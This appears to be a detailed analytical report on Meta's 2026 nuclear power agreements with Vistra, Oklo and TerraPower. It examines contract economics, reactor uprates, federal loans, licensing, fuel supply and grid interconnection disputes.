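Of the three companies in Meta's nuclear announcement, only Vistra has operating reactors. It has agreed to sell Meta the entire existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse, two plants on Ohio's Lake Erie shore, for 20 years. Meta is also buying the extra power from planned uprates at both plants and at Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant northwest of Pittsburgh. Vistra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the U.S. securities regulator, breaks the uprates down by plant.

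| Plant | Existing output | Sold to Meta from existing output | Planned uprate | Increase | Current license ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 1,268 MW | 1,268 MW | 213 MW | 17% | 2046 |
| Davis-Besse | 908 MW | 908 MW | 80 MW | 9% | 2037 |
| Beaver Valley | 1,872 MW | None | 140 MW | 7% | 2036 and 2047 |
| Total | 4,048 MW | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | 11% | |

The reactors are already operating, but Vistra has only announced the uprates. Jim Burke, Vistra's chief executive, told investors in February 2026 that the company expected to complete the Perry uprate in the fourth quarter of 2031 and one more uprate in each of the following three years, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Vistra Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). The Perry uprate accounts for nearly half of the added power.

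Vistra was due to start delivering power to Meta from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later. As of 6 December, it had not announced the first deliveries from Perry. The schedule seems to have held until at least early November, because the company's 2027 forecast includes income from the Perry contract (Ryder, 2026, *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

### What Meta buys when the power goes to everyone

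Meta will pay Vistra an agreed price for the plants' energy and capacity. The deal protects Meta against rising market prices for 20 years and gives it capacity to offset what its data centers would otherwise owe. Meta will presumably also count the output toward its clean energy goal. Other customers in PJM will still use the electricity.

Vistra hasn't published the contracts, so they could be physical or financial. A physical contract is possible because Perry and New Albany are both in PJM. Under such a contract, PJM would credit Perry's output to Meta's account and subtract what Meta's buildings draw from the grid. Perry averages more than 1,100 MW, but the grid-connected part of the campus could draw only an estimated 440 MW in January 2026. Meta would have to use the surplus at other sites in PJM or sell it.

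Location affects the price under either kind of contract. PJM sets separate prices for different points on its network, and they diverge when lines are too full to carry more cheap power toward a city. Suppose electricity sells for $45 per MWh at Perry and $50 at New Albany. Meta bears the $5 difference if Vistra delivers the power at the plant, and Vistra bears it if the contract requires delivery near New Albany. On Perry's output, that difference would come to $50 million a year.

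Under its own contract with Vistra, Amazon will build a data center on the grounds of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas to use 1,200 MW there, and plans to provide an equal amount of backup generation. Meta doesn't need a site beside a reactor or backup for Perry. In February, an analyst asked whether changes to PJM's market rules would affect the Meta contracts. Vistra said they wouldn't, because the contracts are on the grid side of the meter, according to the Chinese-language summary in StatementDog's *Vistra Corp (VST) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

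The first delivery won't let Meta run more GPUs at New Albany or turn off any gas turbines, because the power stays on the shared grid.

### Perry's output compared with the cluster's needs

At 90% of its full output, Perry produces about 10 TWh a year (1,268 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9), 14% more than a constant 1 GW load would use.

Davis-Besse would add 7.2 TWh, for a total of 17.2 TWh. That is well above the 5 to 7 TWh that a 1 GW site would probably use, and almost enough to run a million GPUs continuously. The uprates would bring the total to about 20.6 TWh.

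These sums hold over a year but not for every hour, because Perry shuts down every two years to refuel, usually for several weeks. Longer shutdowns are rare, but in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had corroded a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant stayed shut for two years. A similar failure today would remove 908 MW from PJM's supply and leave Meta short of the clean energy it had counted on.

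### What the power costs Meta

The contract price is confidential, but Vistra's forecasts allow a rough estimate. The company expects the contracts for existing output to raise its yearly free cash flow by 8% to 10% relative to its 2026 forecast. The midpoint of that forecast was $4.3 billion, so the increase is about $350 million to $430 million. Vistra expects about 80% of the added earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) to become free cash flow, so those earnings come to $430 million to $540 million a year.

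Spread over 17.2 TWh, that comes to $25 to $32 per MWh. If Vistra's baseline is what it would earn selling the same power on the market, this is how much Meta pays above the market price. Kris Moldovan, Vistra's chief financial officer, told investors in August that the company expected a "premium above market" from Meta, according to StatementDog's *Vistra Corp. (VST) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Vistra expects the uprates to add 5% to 7% to its free cash flow, which works out to about $80 to $110 per MWh by the same method. Because Vistra has no existing sales of this power to subtract, that figure should be close to the full price, less a small deduction for fuel and other running costs. At those prices, Meta is paying well above what wholesale electricity in PJM has usually cost.

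A high fixed price may still suit Meta, because market prices in the 2040s could be higher. But paying a premium for existing output doesn't add any generating capacity.

### How an uprate works

A reactor heats water to make steam, which drives a turbine and generator. The reactor's license from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how much heat it may produce. Perry turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so another 213 MW of electricity would take about 630 MW of extra heat, unless new equipment converts a larger share.

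Operators usually raise the heat output by loading more fresh fuel, or more highly enriched fuel, at each refueling. They also pump more water through the system to carry the heat away. The turbine, generator, pumps and transformers must then handle the larger flow of steam and power, and operators often have to replace some of them. A more efficient turbine can also produce more electricity from the same heat.

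The NRC sorts uprates by how much they increase the heat limit:

- Increases of less than 2% rely on more accurate measurement. With better flow meters, an operator knows the reactor's true output more precisely and can run closer to the existing safety limit.
- Increases of up to about 7% use margins in the original design and mostly require new instrument settings.
- Increases of up to 20% usually require major new equipment.

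Perry's planned 17% increase in output would probably need the most extensive kind of work. The NRC already allowed the plant a 5% increase in 2000, and the two increases together would exceed 20% of the original output, so Vistra probably expects a better turbine to provide part of the gain. The smaller percentage increases planned at Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley should require less rebuilding.

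To get an uprate approved, the operator applies to amend the reactor's license and submits new safety calculations. NRC staff check whether the plant could still cool its fuel after an accident, because a reactor that has run at higher power gives off more heat after it shuts down. They also examine the effects on pipes, pumps and the containment building. The public can comment and request a hearing.

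Stronger steam flow can cause problems that calculations miss. After a large uprate at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, vibration cracked the steam dryer, a structure inside the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam. The operator had to shut the reactor down for repairs in 2002. Perry is also a boiling-water reactor with a steam dryer, so the same risk applies there.

The schedule depends largely on refueling, because Vistra can do most of the heavy work only while a reactor is shut down, and each reactor stops to refuel for a few weeks every 18 to 24 months. Large turbines and generators also take years to order and build. The plants also need PJM's approval to send more power into the grid, and StatementDog's summary of the February call lists nuclear uprates among the projects that face interconnection and permitting challenges.

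None of this commits Vistra to finishing all four uprates. The company expects to spend less than 20% of the total cost by the end of 2028. It also warns in its filing that the uprates depend on "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances", but doesn't explain who could end the agreements or when.

### The federal loan

On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026), the loan would finance the 433 MW of uprates and modernize the plants to support another 20 years of operation. Vistra must still meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the department signs the final documents and pays out any money.

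Dividing $4.2 billion by 433,000 kilowatts gives about $9,700 per added kilowatt. The table compares that with some other projects.

| Project | Cost per kilowatt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra's uprates | $9,700 | Maximum federal loan, including modernization |
| Constellation's uprates at Byron and Braidwood, Illinois | About $5,900 | $800 million for 135 MW |
| First two Socrates gas plants | $5,000 | $2 billion for 400 MW of promised output, before fuel |
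| Vogtle 3 and 4, new reactors in Georgia | About $16,000 | Roughly $35 billion for 2,200 MW |

The figure for Vistra could be too high or too low. Some of the loan pays for work that keeps the reactors running without adding output, so the uprates alone should cost less than the total. But the department's loans usually cover no more than 80% of a project. If that limit applied here, the program would cost at least $5.25 billion, or $12,100 per added kilowatt. The commitment also includes an option to finance uprates at Comanche Peak, and the department hasn't said whether that money would come out of the $4.2 billion.

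Judging by the estimated contract price, modernization seems to take a substantial share of the loan. Repaying $9,700 per kilowatt over 20 years at 5% interest costs about $780 a year. A kilowatt running at 90% output produces 7.9 MWh a year, so the repayments come to $99 per MWh. That would use up most or all of the $80 to $110 that Meta seems to be paying for the new power, leaving little for fuel or profit. Vistra nevertheless expects a mid-teens percentage return on its own money. It can probably earn that only if much of the loan pays for other work, or if federal tax credits for new clean capacity cover part of the cost.

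The loan and the Meta contract support each other. A lender is more willing to finance an uprate when a buyer has already promised to take the power. A federal loan should carry a lower interest rate than a private one, and on $4.2 billion, each percentage point lower saves $42 million a year. If Vistra defaulted, taxpayers would bear some of the loss.

### Licenses that end before the contracts

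Perry's contract and license both run to 2046. Davis-Besse's contract should run to December 2047, but its license ends in 2037, so Vistra needs a new license to deliver the second half of the power it has sold from the plant. The license for Beaver Valley's older reactor ends in 2036, a few years after its uprate should enter service.

The NRC has renewed the licenses of all four reactors once, extending each from 40 years to 60. A second renewal would allow operation for up to 80 years. The applicant has to show how it will manage aging in parts that are difficult or impossible to replace, such as the concrete around the reactor vessel and the vessel itself, which neutrons gradually make more brittle.

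Vistra said in January 2026 that it would begin planning second renewals for all three plants. In February, Burke still described the applications as something the contracts would allow the company to make. The renewals and uprates remain plans, and neither these statements nor the Energy Department's October announcement mentions a filed application for either.

Vistra still has time to apply to renew its reactors' licenses. Under a long-standing NRC rule, a company that applies at least five years before a license expires may keep operating the reactor past that date while the agency reviews the application. To qualify, Vistra would have to apply by early 2031 for Beaver Valley's older reactor and by spring 2032 for Davis-Besse. It will have to decide on both renewals before it finishes the uprates.

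### The case against buying existing output

The main objection is that if Meta draws another gigawatt from the grid and buys a gigawatt of Perry's existing output, the region has a gigawatt more demand and no more supply. Only the uprates would add supply. Vistra describes "more than 15%" of the contracted power as new, and the exact share is 17%.

Perry's output stays on the grid, so the contract doesn't physically take power away from other customers, as critics sometimes say such contracts do. The region would be just as short of power if Meta built the same data center and signed no contract. The harm to others comes from the added demand, which pushes up market prices. Jesse Jenkins's warning about Prometheus concerned this effect.

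The contracts do leave less for others in two narrower markets. A city utility that wanted a 20-year fixed price for Perry's power can no longer get one. And if Meta claims the output as its own clean energy, other customers in Ohio can't properly count it toward their own, even though their electricity comes from the same mix as before.

Cost helps explain why technology companies buy existing output anyway. Power from existing plants is cheaper partly because nothing has to be built. In August, Vistra told analysts that contract prices for existing plants were still lower than those a new plant would need, according to StatementDog's summary.

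Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of Constellation, argues that insisting on new supply first would hold back the economy. If every data center had to wait for new power plants, he said, "we might as well hand over the keys to China", as reported in Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Dominguez sells power from existing reactors, so he benefits if buyers agree. His argument supports letting data centers connect before new plants are ready, but an existing plant is still not a new source of power. Microsoft's contract with Constellation is a clearer example of one that adds supply, because Microsoft's promise to buy the output supports the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, planned for the second half of 2027.

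Vistra's stronger reply came from Stacey Doré, its strategy chief, who said that as recently as 2020 all three plants "were on a path to retirement." Meta said the deals would help finance the expansions and extend the plants' lives, according to The Energy Mag's *Vistra, Meta Strike 20-Year Nuclear Power Deal Amid Rising AI Demand*. If the plants would otherwise close, keeping them open helps the grid as much as building new ones of the same size.

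### How close the plants came to closing

FirstEnergy Solutions, a subsidiary of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, owned all three plants in 2018. In March of that year it announced that it would close Davis-Besse in 2020, and Perry and Beaver Valley in 2021. It filed for bankruptcy a few days later.

Cheap shale gas had driven down electricity prices. The average wholesale price in PJM was about $27 per MWh in 2019 and $22 in 2020, while a typical single-reactor plant cost around $40 per MWh to run. Perry and Davis-Besse have one reactor each, so they spread the cost of guards, engineers and control room staff over less electricity than a two-reactor plant does. Capacity payments made up only part of the shortfall.

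In July 2019, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine signed House Bill 6, which created a charge on electricity bills to give Perry and Davis-Besse about $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027, or roughly $9 per MWh. The owner promptly withdrew its plans to close them. It emerged from bankruptcy in February 2020 as an independent company, Energy Harbor, and canceled Beaver Valley's closure the following month, citing Pennsylvania's plan to make fossil-fuel plants pay for their carbon emissions.

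Doré's date of 2020 is therefore accurate for Beaver Valley, whose existing output Meta isn't buying. The owner had withdrawn the closure notices for the two Ohio plants in 2019, although it was still counting on the subsidy for them.

In July 2020, federal agents arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, over a scheme in which FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about $60 million to secure the law that created the subsidy. A jury convicted him in 2023. A court had blocked the nuclear charge before anyone paid it, and the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in March 2021.

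The plants stayed open after losing their state support, even though no technology company was buying their power. This is the most important fact in their history for judging Vistra's reply. Rising gas prices helped, as PJM's average power price recovered to about $40 per MWh in 2021 and reached $80 in 2022.

In August 2022, Congress partly protected existing reactors against another collapse in power prices by creating a tax credit in the Inflation Reduction Act, which runs from 2024 to 2032. Before adjustments for inflation, the credit pays up to $15 per MWh. It shrinks by 80 cents for every dollar per MWh a plant earns above $25, reaching zero at about $44. A plant that sells power at $30 would get another $11, for a total of $41. At 2020's average price of $22, it would have received $37, which would have closed most of the gap that had threatened Perry and Davis-Besse.

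Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor in March 2023, seven months after the credit became law, and completed the purchase about a year later, according to Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026). It offered $3 billion in cash, took on about $430 million of debt and gave the sellers a 15% stake in a new subsidiary. Vistra would not have paid that much for reactors it expected to close. The U.S. Justice Department worried that Vistra, which already owned many plants in PJM, would gain too much power over the market, and Vistra offered to sell two other plants to win approval (Nuclear News' *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*).

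Energy Harbor applied in July 2023 to renew Perry's license, and the NRC approved a 20-year renewal in July 2025, before the Meta contract. Without the renewal, the license would have expired in 2026, the year deliveries to Meta were to start.

### Which investments needed Meta

Vistra's own figures suggest that the plants didn't need Meta to keep running over the next few years. Burke told investors that the contracts for existing output "won't require any additional spend". Moldovan forecast in August that Vistra's earnings would still grow in 2027 without the Meta premium, supported by higher prices in PJM and the protection provided by the nuclear tax credit. PJM prices for future delivery had risen further by November, according to Ryder, and the plants earn more from capacity than they did a few years ago. Beaver Valley is still running with no long-term buyer for its existing 1,872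 MW.

Much of the premium may therefore go to shareholders. Vistra's forecast of cash flow per share through 2030 effectively assumes about $3 billion of share buybacks a year. Moldovan called this a simplifying assumption and said the company would prefer growth projects that offered higher returns. But nothing Vistra has published requires it to spend the income from Perry and Davis-Besse on new generation.

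There is a stronger case that the uprates depend on Meta. They cost far more per kilowatt than Vistra would want to risk on market prices alone, and they will take until 2034. But Vistra expects the payments for the uprates alone to meet its target return. If so, Meta could have bought the 433 MW of new power without the 2,176 MW of existing output. Vistra might have refused, since a buyer for both is more attractive, but the uprates don't seem to need the larger deal financially.

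The effect of Meta's contract on second license renewals is the hardest to judge. The tax credit expires after 2032, just as Vistra must decide whether to seek a renewal for Davis-Besse, and electricity prices can fall quickly. PJM's average dropped from $80 per MWh in 2022 to about $31 in 2023. A guaranteed buyer until 2047 makes it much easier to spend money on a plant whose license would otherwise expire in 2037, so the contract probably makes a longer life for Davis-Besse more likely. But Vistra was already preparing to extend the plant's life, and says in its filing that the planned spending includes some life-extension investments it "expected to otherwise make" before seeking renewals.

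Beaver Valley will provide some evidence on this point. Vistra wants to sell the plant's existing output under a long-term contract too, as part of up to 3.2 GW it still hopes to sell from there and Comanche Peak. If Vistra applies to renew the older reactor's license before finding a buyer, that would suggest high power prices and the promised uprates are reason enough to keep a plant open.

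## Oklo: a planned reactor campus in Pike County, Ohio

Unlike Vistra, Oklo has never run a commercial power reactor. The California company plans to build up to 1.2 GW of small reactors in Pike County, in southern Ohio, and Meta has agreed to help pay for the early work. In January 2026, Oklo said the first phase could come online "as early as 2030" and the whole campus by 2034. So far it has bought the land, applied for a grid connection and ordered some of the fuel, but it has only announced the reactors.

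The 206-acre site once belonged to the U.S. Department of Energy. The department also owned the nearby Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where uranium enrichment ended in 2001. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative, a nonprofit that finds new uses for the department's land, helped arrange the sale.

Oklo's first Aurora reactor, under construction at Idaho National Laboratory, should produce 75 MW. The Ohio campus would need 16 reactors of that size, according to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Oklo has changed the Aurora's size several times. It began talks with the NRC in 2016 about a 1.5 MW version, and in 2023 it planned two 15 MW reactors for Pike County. The Ohio plan has grown from 30 MW to 1,200 MW in less than three years.

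At 90% of full output, one Aurora would produce about 0.6 TWh a year, and 16 would produce 9.5 TWh, slightly less than Perry. A single Aurora could supply roughly 37,000 of Meta's GB200 GPUs, including cooling. Shutting down one of the 16 reactors to refuel would reduce the campus's output by only 6%.

Small reactors usually cost more per megawatt than large ones because each needs its own vessel, controls and staff. Oklo expects about 35 permanent jobs per reactor and another 40 to 50 for every eight reactors, according to its project brochure, *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio*. That comes to 640 to 660 people for the full campus, about as many as a large single-reactor plant employs. Oklo doesn't seem to expect to save much on labor, so it would have to save money by building the same design repeatedly.

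### How a sodium-cooled fast reactor works

When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases heat and two or three fast-moving neutrons, which can split other atoms. In an ordinary reactor such as Perry, water slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. A fast reactor such as the Aurora doesn't slow them, so it needs fuel with a higher share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while the Aurora needs high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20%.

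Fast neutrons can also split plutonium and other heavy elements that build up in used fuel. Oklo therefore hopes to recycle used fuel eventually, and to start some reactors on plutonium.

The Aurora's coolant is liquid sodium, a metal that carries heat well and barely slows the neutrons. Sodium melts at 98°C and boils at about 880°C. These reactors run at roughly 500°C, so the sodium stays liquid near atmospheric pressure, whereas Perry's water has to be at about 70 times that pressure to carry away heat at a useful temperature. In most designs, the sodium around the core heats a separate loop of sodium, which then boils water to drive a turbine. The extra loop keeps water away from the radioactive sodium.

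The best evidence for this kind of reactor comes from Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a government reactor in Idaho that ran for three decades until 1994 and produced up to 20 MW of electricity. In 1986, its operators switched off the main cooling pumps at full power and prevented the emergency shutdown system from acting. The core expanded as it heated up, more neutrons escaped, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. An Aurora would produce nearly four times as much electricity, so Oklo will have to show that the larger core behaves the same way.

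Sodium's main drawback is that it burns in air and reacts violently with water, so even a small leak can shut a plant down for years. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995, a few months after it first supplied power, and ran for only about 250 days in total before Japan decided to scrap it. Russia has operated a large sodium-cooled reactor since 1980 and added a bigger one in the 2010s. The technology can work commercially, but no American company sells power from it. TerraPower, Meta's other partner for new reactors, also uses sodium.

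### What Meta is paying for

Meta can pay Oklo for some of the power years before delivery, and Oklo spends the money on nuclear fuel and developing the first phase. Oklo needs the money early because it has to order fuel and prepare a license application long before it can sell electricity, and banks rarely lend to a project at that stage.

Neither the January announcement nor a November one about fuel gives the size of the prepayment. On its first-quarter earnings call, Oklo (2026) reported that its operations used $17.9 million of cash. Its net loss of $33.1 million, less $15.6 million of stock-based pay, explains nearly all of that, so a large payment from Meta probably didn't arrive before April, unless Oklo recorded it elsewhere in its accounts. The $1.2 billion Oklo raised that quarter came from selling shares.

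By 12 November, Oklo (2026) was describing its fuel purchase as "supported by Meta's prepayment for future Oklo power production," so Meta had presumably started paying or promised a definite sum.

It is also unclear how much power Meta must buy. In January, Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, called Meta's promise a "funding commitment in support of early procurement and development activity", which is much less than a promise to buy 1.2 GW for decades. The brochure mentions a "multi-billion-dollar clean energy agreement" but gives no price, contract length or minimum number of reactors. The risks Oklo listed in the January announcement include the need for financing to build its plants and unspecified "risks related to power purchase agreements".

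The companies haven't said in these announcements what happens to Meta's money if Oklo cancels the campus. A customer that pays in advance without collateral generally has the same claim as other unsecured creditors if the supplier goes bankrupt. Spending the money on fuel limits the risk somewhat, because HALEU is scarce and another reactor developer would probably buy it. Money spent on site studies or engineering would be much harder to recover.

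### Where the fuel will come from

For years, Russia was the only commercial supplier of HALEU. In 2023, the American company Centrus Energy started a small enrichment line in Piketon, near Oklo's site. The line can make about 900 kilograms a year for the Energy Department. Oklo's Idaho reactor has an allocation of about five metric tons, which the government recovered from EBR-II's old fuel. The Piketon line would need more than five years to produce that much.

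Oklo signed contracts with Centrus on 12 November 2026 for enough HALEU to run up to five Auroras for several years. Deliveries are due to begin in 2029, from new centrifuges that Centrus is adding at Piketon. Oklo will pay partly in advance, so some of Meta's money will help build an enrichment plant. Centrus had only recently shipped the first of the new centrifuges when Oklo signed. Centrus says it has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for uranium from the expansion, so the plant doesn't depend on Oklo alone.

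Five Auroras would produce 375 MW, or 31% of the planned 1.2 GW. The other 11 reactors, which would produce 825 MW, have no fuel under contract. The 375 MW is a maximum for Ohio, because Oklo also intends to use the Centrus fuel for other Aurora projects and to refuel the Idaho reactor. If a fifth of that fuel went elsewhere, Ohio would have enough for 300 MW.

The contracts also don't cover turning the HALEU into finished fuel. Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, which a processor must convert to metal before Oklo can cast it into fuel. Oklo is developing a fuel factory at Idaho National Laboratory to supply the first Aurora reactor and later ones. As of May, it had finished the factory's design and early site work but had not awarded the main construction contract.

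DeWitte said in May that Oklo was also looking at government stocks of uranium and plutonium to fuel the Ohio reactors. The Energy Department is offering reactor companies 20 tons of surplus plutonium from the weapons program, which DeWitte said could replace 160 to 200 tons of HALEU. The plutonium already exists, so it could be ready sooner than uranium from a plant that Centrus is still building. But Oklo is only a candidate to receive some of it, and plutonium needs heavier security because it can be used in weapons. DeWitte described it as a limited stock for starting reactors that would later switch to HALEU or recycled fuel.

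### The project PJM dropped is in Virginia

On 3 August 2026, PJM removed a 750 MW Oklo project from its latest interconnection study. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle* that Oklo had not shown the plant could ride through a sudden drop in grid voltage. TMIA, a nuclear watchdog group, took the project to be the Ohio campus and, in a post with the same title, called it "a far cry from the 1.2 GW of nuclear generation" that Oklo had announced.

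TMIA had the wrong project. The plant would connect to the grid at two substations in Virginia, and Oklo's head of communications, Bonita Chester, confirmed its location to Nuclear News (*Oklo claims PJM improperly dropped its Virginia project*, 2026). She said the project was at an early stage and Oklo had not settled on its mix of generators.

According to Oklo's *Emergency Complaint, Request for Fast Track Processing* (2026), the "mixed technology" in the application consists of 150 MW of nuclear power, 300 MW of natural gas and 300 MW of fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without burning it. Only a fifth of the output would be nuclear, the equivalent of two Auroras. The public version of the complaint leaves out Oklo's reasons for choosing this mix, but gas plants and fuel cells can start years before a reactor. Meta is using gas at New Albany for much the same reason. Nothing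 Oklo has published about Pike County mentions gas or fuel cells.

The dispute is about a standard test of how a proposed power plant would respond to a fault on the grid. When lightning strikes a power line, for example, the voltage nearby can collapse for a fraction of a second until switches isolate the fault. Power plants have to stay connected and return to stable operation afterward. If a plant trips off, the grid loses generation when it is least stable, which can cause other plants to fail. Developers therefore give PJM a computer model of each proposed plant, and PJM uses it to simulate a fault.

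In May, PJM told Oklo that its model produced errors and gave it ten business days to fix them. According to PJM (2026), the revised model was still unstable when engineers tested the whole plant at 750 MW. PJM allows only one round of corrections because it has to combine all the models into one before it can study any of them. PJM said reinstating Oklo would delay the other 715 projects by up to two months.

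Oklo argued that PJM's guidelines require the fault test only for equipment that connects through power electronics, which includes the fuel cells but not the gas generators or the reactors. It also complained about poor communication. PJM had posted its remaining objections on an online portal on 24 June without sending an email, and it hadn't answered two requests for a call. The portal's form for fuel cells also had fields for the properties of a spinning generator, so Oklo's consultant had entered the fuel cells as solar panels.

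Oklo asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, to restore the project's place. FERC denied the complaint on 24 September because Oklo had not shown that PJM broke its own rules, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Oklo's criticism of the missing email seems fair, but Oklo never claimed that the model it had submitted was stable as a whole, and it offered to send a better one.

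The ruling doesn't affect Pike County directly. Oklo filed separate PJM applications for the Ohio campus in the same round and said in May that the review would take months, possibly more than a year. It isn't clear from the filings in the Virginia case whether PJM accepted the Ohio applications. Oklo expected the Virginia project to lose at least 14 months by missing the round, and a similar delay in Ohio would make a 2030 start very difficult. A reactor that is ready to generate may also have to wait for a grid connection. Constellation warned that its restarted reactor at Three Mile Island could sit idle for up to three years without special permission to connect sooner, which FERC later granted.

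### Can the first Ohio reactor start in 2030?

The Idaho reactor is the best guide to the Ohio schedule, because it is the only Aurora under construction.

| | First Aurora, Idaho | Pike County campus |
|---|---|---|
| Overall status | Under construction | Only announced |
| Site work | Ground broken September 2025, reactor excavation nearly finished August 2026 | Land bought, planning under way |
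| Safety approval | Third of five Energy Department steps passed in June 2026 | Operating license still needed from the NRC |
| Fuel | Allocated from government stocks | HALEU contracts for at most five reactors, from 2029 |

Oklo is using two routes to approval. In one, the Energy Department is authorizing the Idaho reactor under a pilot program meant to get new designs running quickly. The department approved the reactor's preliminary safety analysis in June, and World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) called the approval a major step. Oklo (2026) said on its second-quarter earnings call that the final analysis would come closer to the start of operation, followed by a readiness review and permission to start.

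Oklo plans to seek approval for the Ohio campus from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In January 2022, the NRC rejected Oklo's application for the 1.5 MW Aurora because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and the systems meant to prevent them. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo may apply again. As of September 2026, it was still in pre-application talks with the agency. The NRC has since approved a report on the design rules for the Idaho Aurora, which Oklo can cite in future applications rather than argue the same points again.

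Oklo hopes to use a new NRC rule, Part 57, for most of its later reactors. The rule would let a company license several identical small reactors together, and the NRC has discussed reviews of 6 to 12 months. It would also let the NRC draw on experience from reactors that the Energy Department has authorized. Part 57 was still a proposal in May, when DeWitte said the NRC might have it ready later in the year.

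Oklo's timetable for Ohio may have slipped. In an April fact sheet, Oklo (2026) expected pre-construction work to begin in 2026, but news coverage in August put pre-construction in 2027 and groundbreaking in 2028. On its August earnings call, Oklo described a preliminary agreement for the construction company Kiewit to help plan the first phase, which is more consistent with the later dates.

If Oklo breaks ground in 2028, it would have at most three years to build and start a reactor before the end of 2030. In Idaho, the excavation alone took almost a year after the groundbreaking ceremony to be nearly finished. Oklo would also need to receive fuel from Centrus in 2029, convert and cast it, and load it on time. A 2030 start is possible if the NRC finishes Part 57 soon and reviews the application within a year, but the schedule has almost no slack, and a delay of a year or more seems likely.

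The 2034 target is harder still. To finish 16 reactors between January 2030 and December 2034, Oklo would have to complete one about every four months, or roughly every ten weeks if the first started in January 2032. The 375 MW with fuel under contract is a more useful figure than 1.2 GW for estimating how much nuclear power Meta might get from Pike County by 2035.

### What the Texas test reactor proves

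Skeptics can point to the rejected license application, the repeated changes in size and now the failed grid application. TMIA sees a pattern in the two rejections and blames both on missing information. The comparison is a little unfair, because one application concerned reactor safety and the other a computer model of a plant that was mostly gas and fuel cells. But both agencies need detailed technical evidence on a fixed schedule, and Oklo will have to provide it for the Ohio project too.

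Oklo's main reply is that it has now built a reactor. Its Groves test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality in August 2026, meaning it sustained a chain reaction. Among reactors in the Energy Department's pilot program, it was the fifth to do so and the first on private land, according to Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026). Oklo had finished the building in 229 days. In November the department cleared Groves for unrestricted operation, as World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported.

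This is progress for a company that previously had only plans. Oklo had to hire and train operators, find suppliers, write safety procedures and satisfy federal reviewers, and it will need the same skills in Ohio.

But Groves is for making radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and it produces no electricity. Its design differs from the Aurora's, so it can't show whether Oklo can handle hot sodium, make metal fuel or run a turbine reliably for years. A reactor can also reach criticality at very low power, well before it produces the heat of full operation. And Oklo built Groves under the Energy Department's process, so the NRC hasn't tested its work there. DeWitte acknowledged in August that Groves "did not eliminate the project-specific risks associated with future facilities" and that the Aurora was larger and more complex.

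Groves also came close to its deadline, missing the program's target of 4 July 2026 by about a month. Bloomberg Law's *Oklo Targets Mid-2026 Start for US Nuclear Reactor, CEO Says* (2025) reported that in September 2025 DeWitte expected at least one of Oklo's three pilot reactors to start by mid-2026 and the others to be running by 2027. The Idaho Aurora is much less likely to meet its date. Its excavation was nearly complete in August 2026, which would leave Oklo about 16 months to build, fuel and start the reactor before the end of 2027.

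Money is a further constraint. Oklo had $2.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026. The Ohio campus would cost $6 billion if it were as cheap per kilowatt as the first two Socrates gas plants, and about $19 billion if it cost as much as the Vogtle reactors in Georgia. *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Faces A $6.3 Billion Funding Gap* (Scott, 2026) cites analysts who expect the company to use up about $6.3 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. Oklo's existing money would cover more than a third of that, so the gap would be smaller than the title states. The company is also paying for a fuel factory, a recycling plant in Tennessee, an isotope business and a reactor for an Air Force base in Alaska.

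Oklo says outside investors could pay for a larger share of each reactor, with Oklo earning money from fuel and operations as well as electricity. It is also exploring government financing. Investors will probably want to see the Idaho reactor working before they pay for 16 more. If Oklo waits for those results, it could avoid repeating mistakes across the Ohio campus, but it would almost certainly miss 2030. To keep that date, it will have to order major parts for Ohio before the Idaho reactor has much of an operating record.

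## TerraPower: rights to as many as eight Natrium reactors

TerraPower is ahead of Oklo in winning federal approval for its first power reactor, but its agreement with Meta is vaguer. The company, founded by Bill Gates, began building its first Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in April 2026. The reactors in the Meta agreement have only been announced, and TerraPower has not said where any of them would go. They would supply up to 2.8 GW, the largest part of the 6.6 GW total.

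### What Meta has agreed to

Meta is helping to pay for early development of the first two Natrium units, which could supply 690 MW "as early as 2032". Early development usually means choosing a site, studying it and preparing a license application. Meta has only "rights for energy" from up to six more units, which could supply about 2.1 GW by 2035.

The companies haven't published the contract, so the exact obligations are unknown. The rights could be an option, which would let Meta require TerraPower to sell it the power on agreed terms, or a right of first refusal, which would require TerraPower to offer Meta the power before selling it to anyone else. Either way, Meta could normally decline the power, and TerraPower wouldn't have to build the reactors. The January announcements give no price or expiry date for the rights.

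Meta's commitment to the first two reactors is also limited. Its funding is for early development, which costs much less than construction, and neither company has said that Meta must buy the output. In January, Nuclear News described the terms as "less developed" than those with Oklo.

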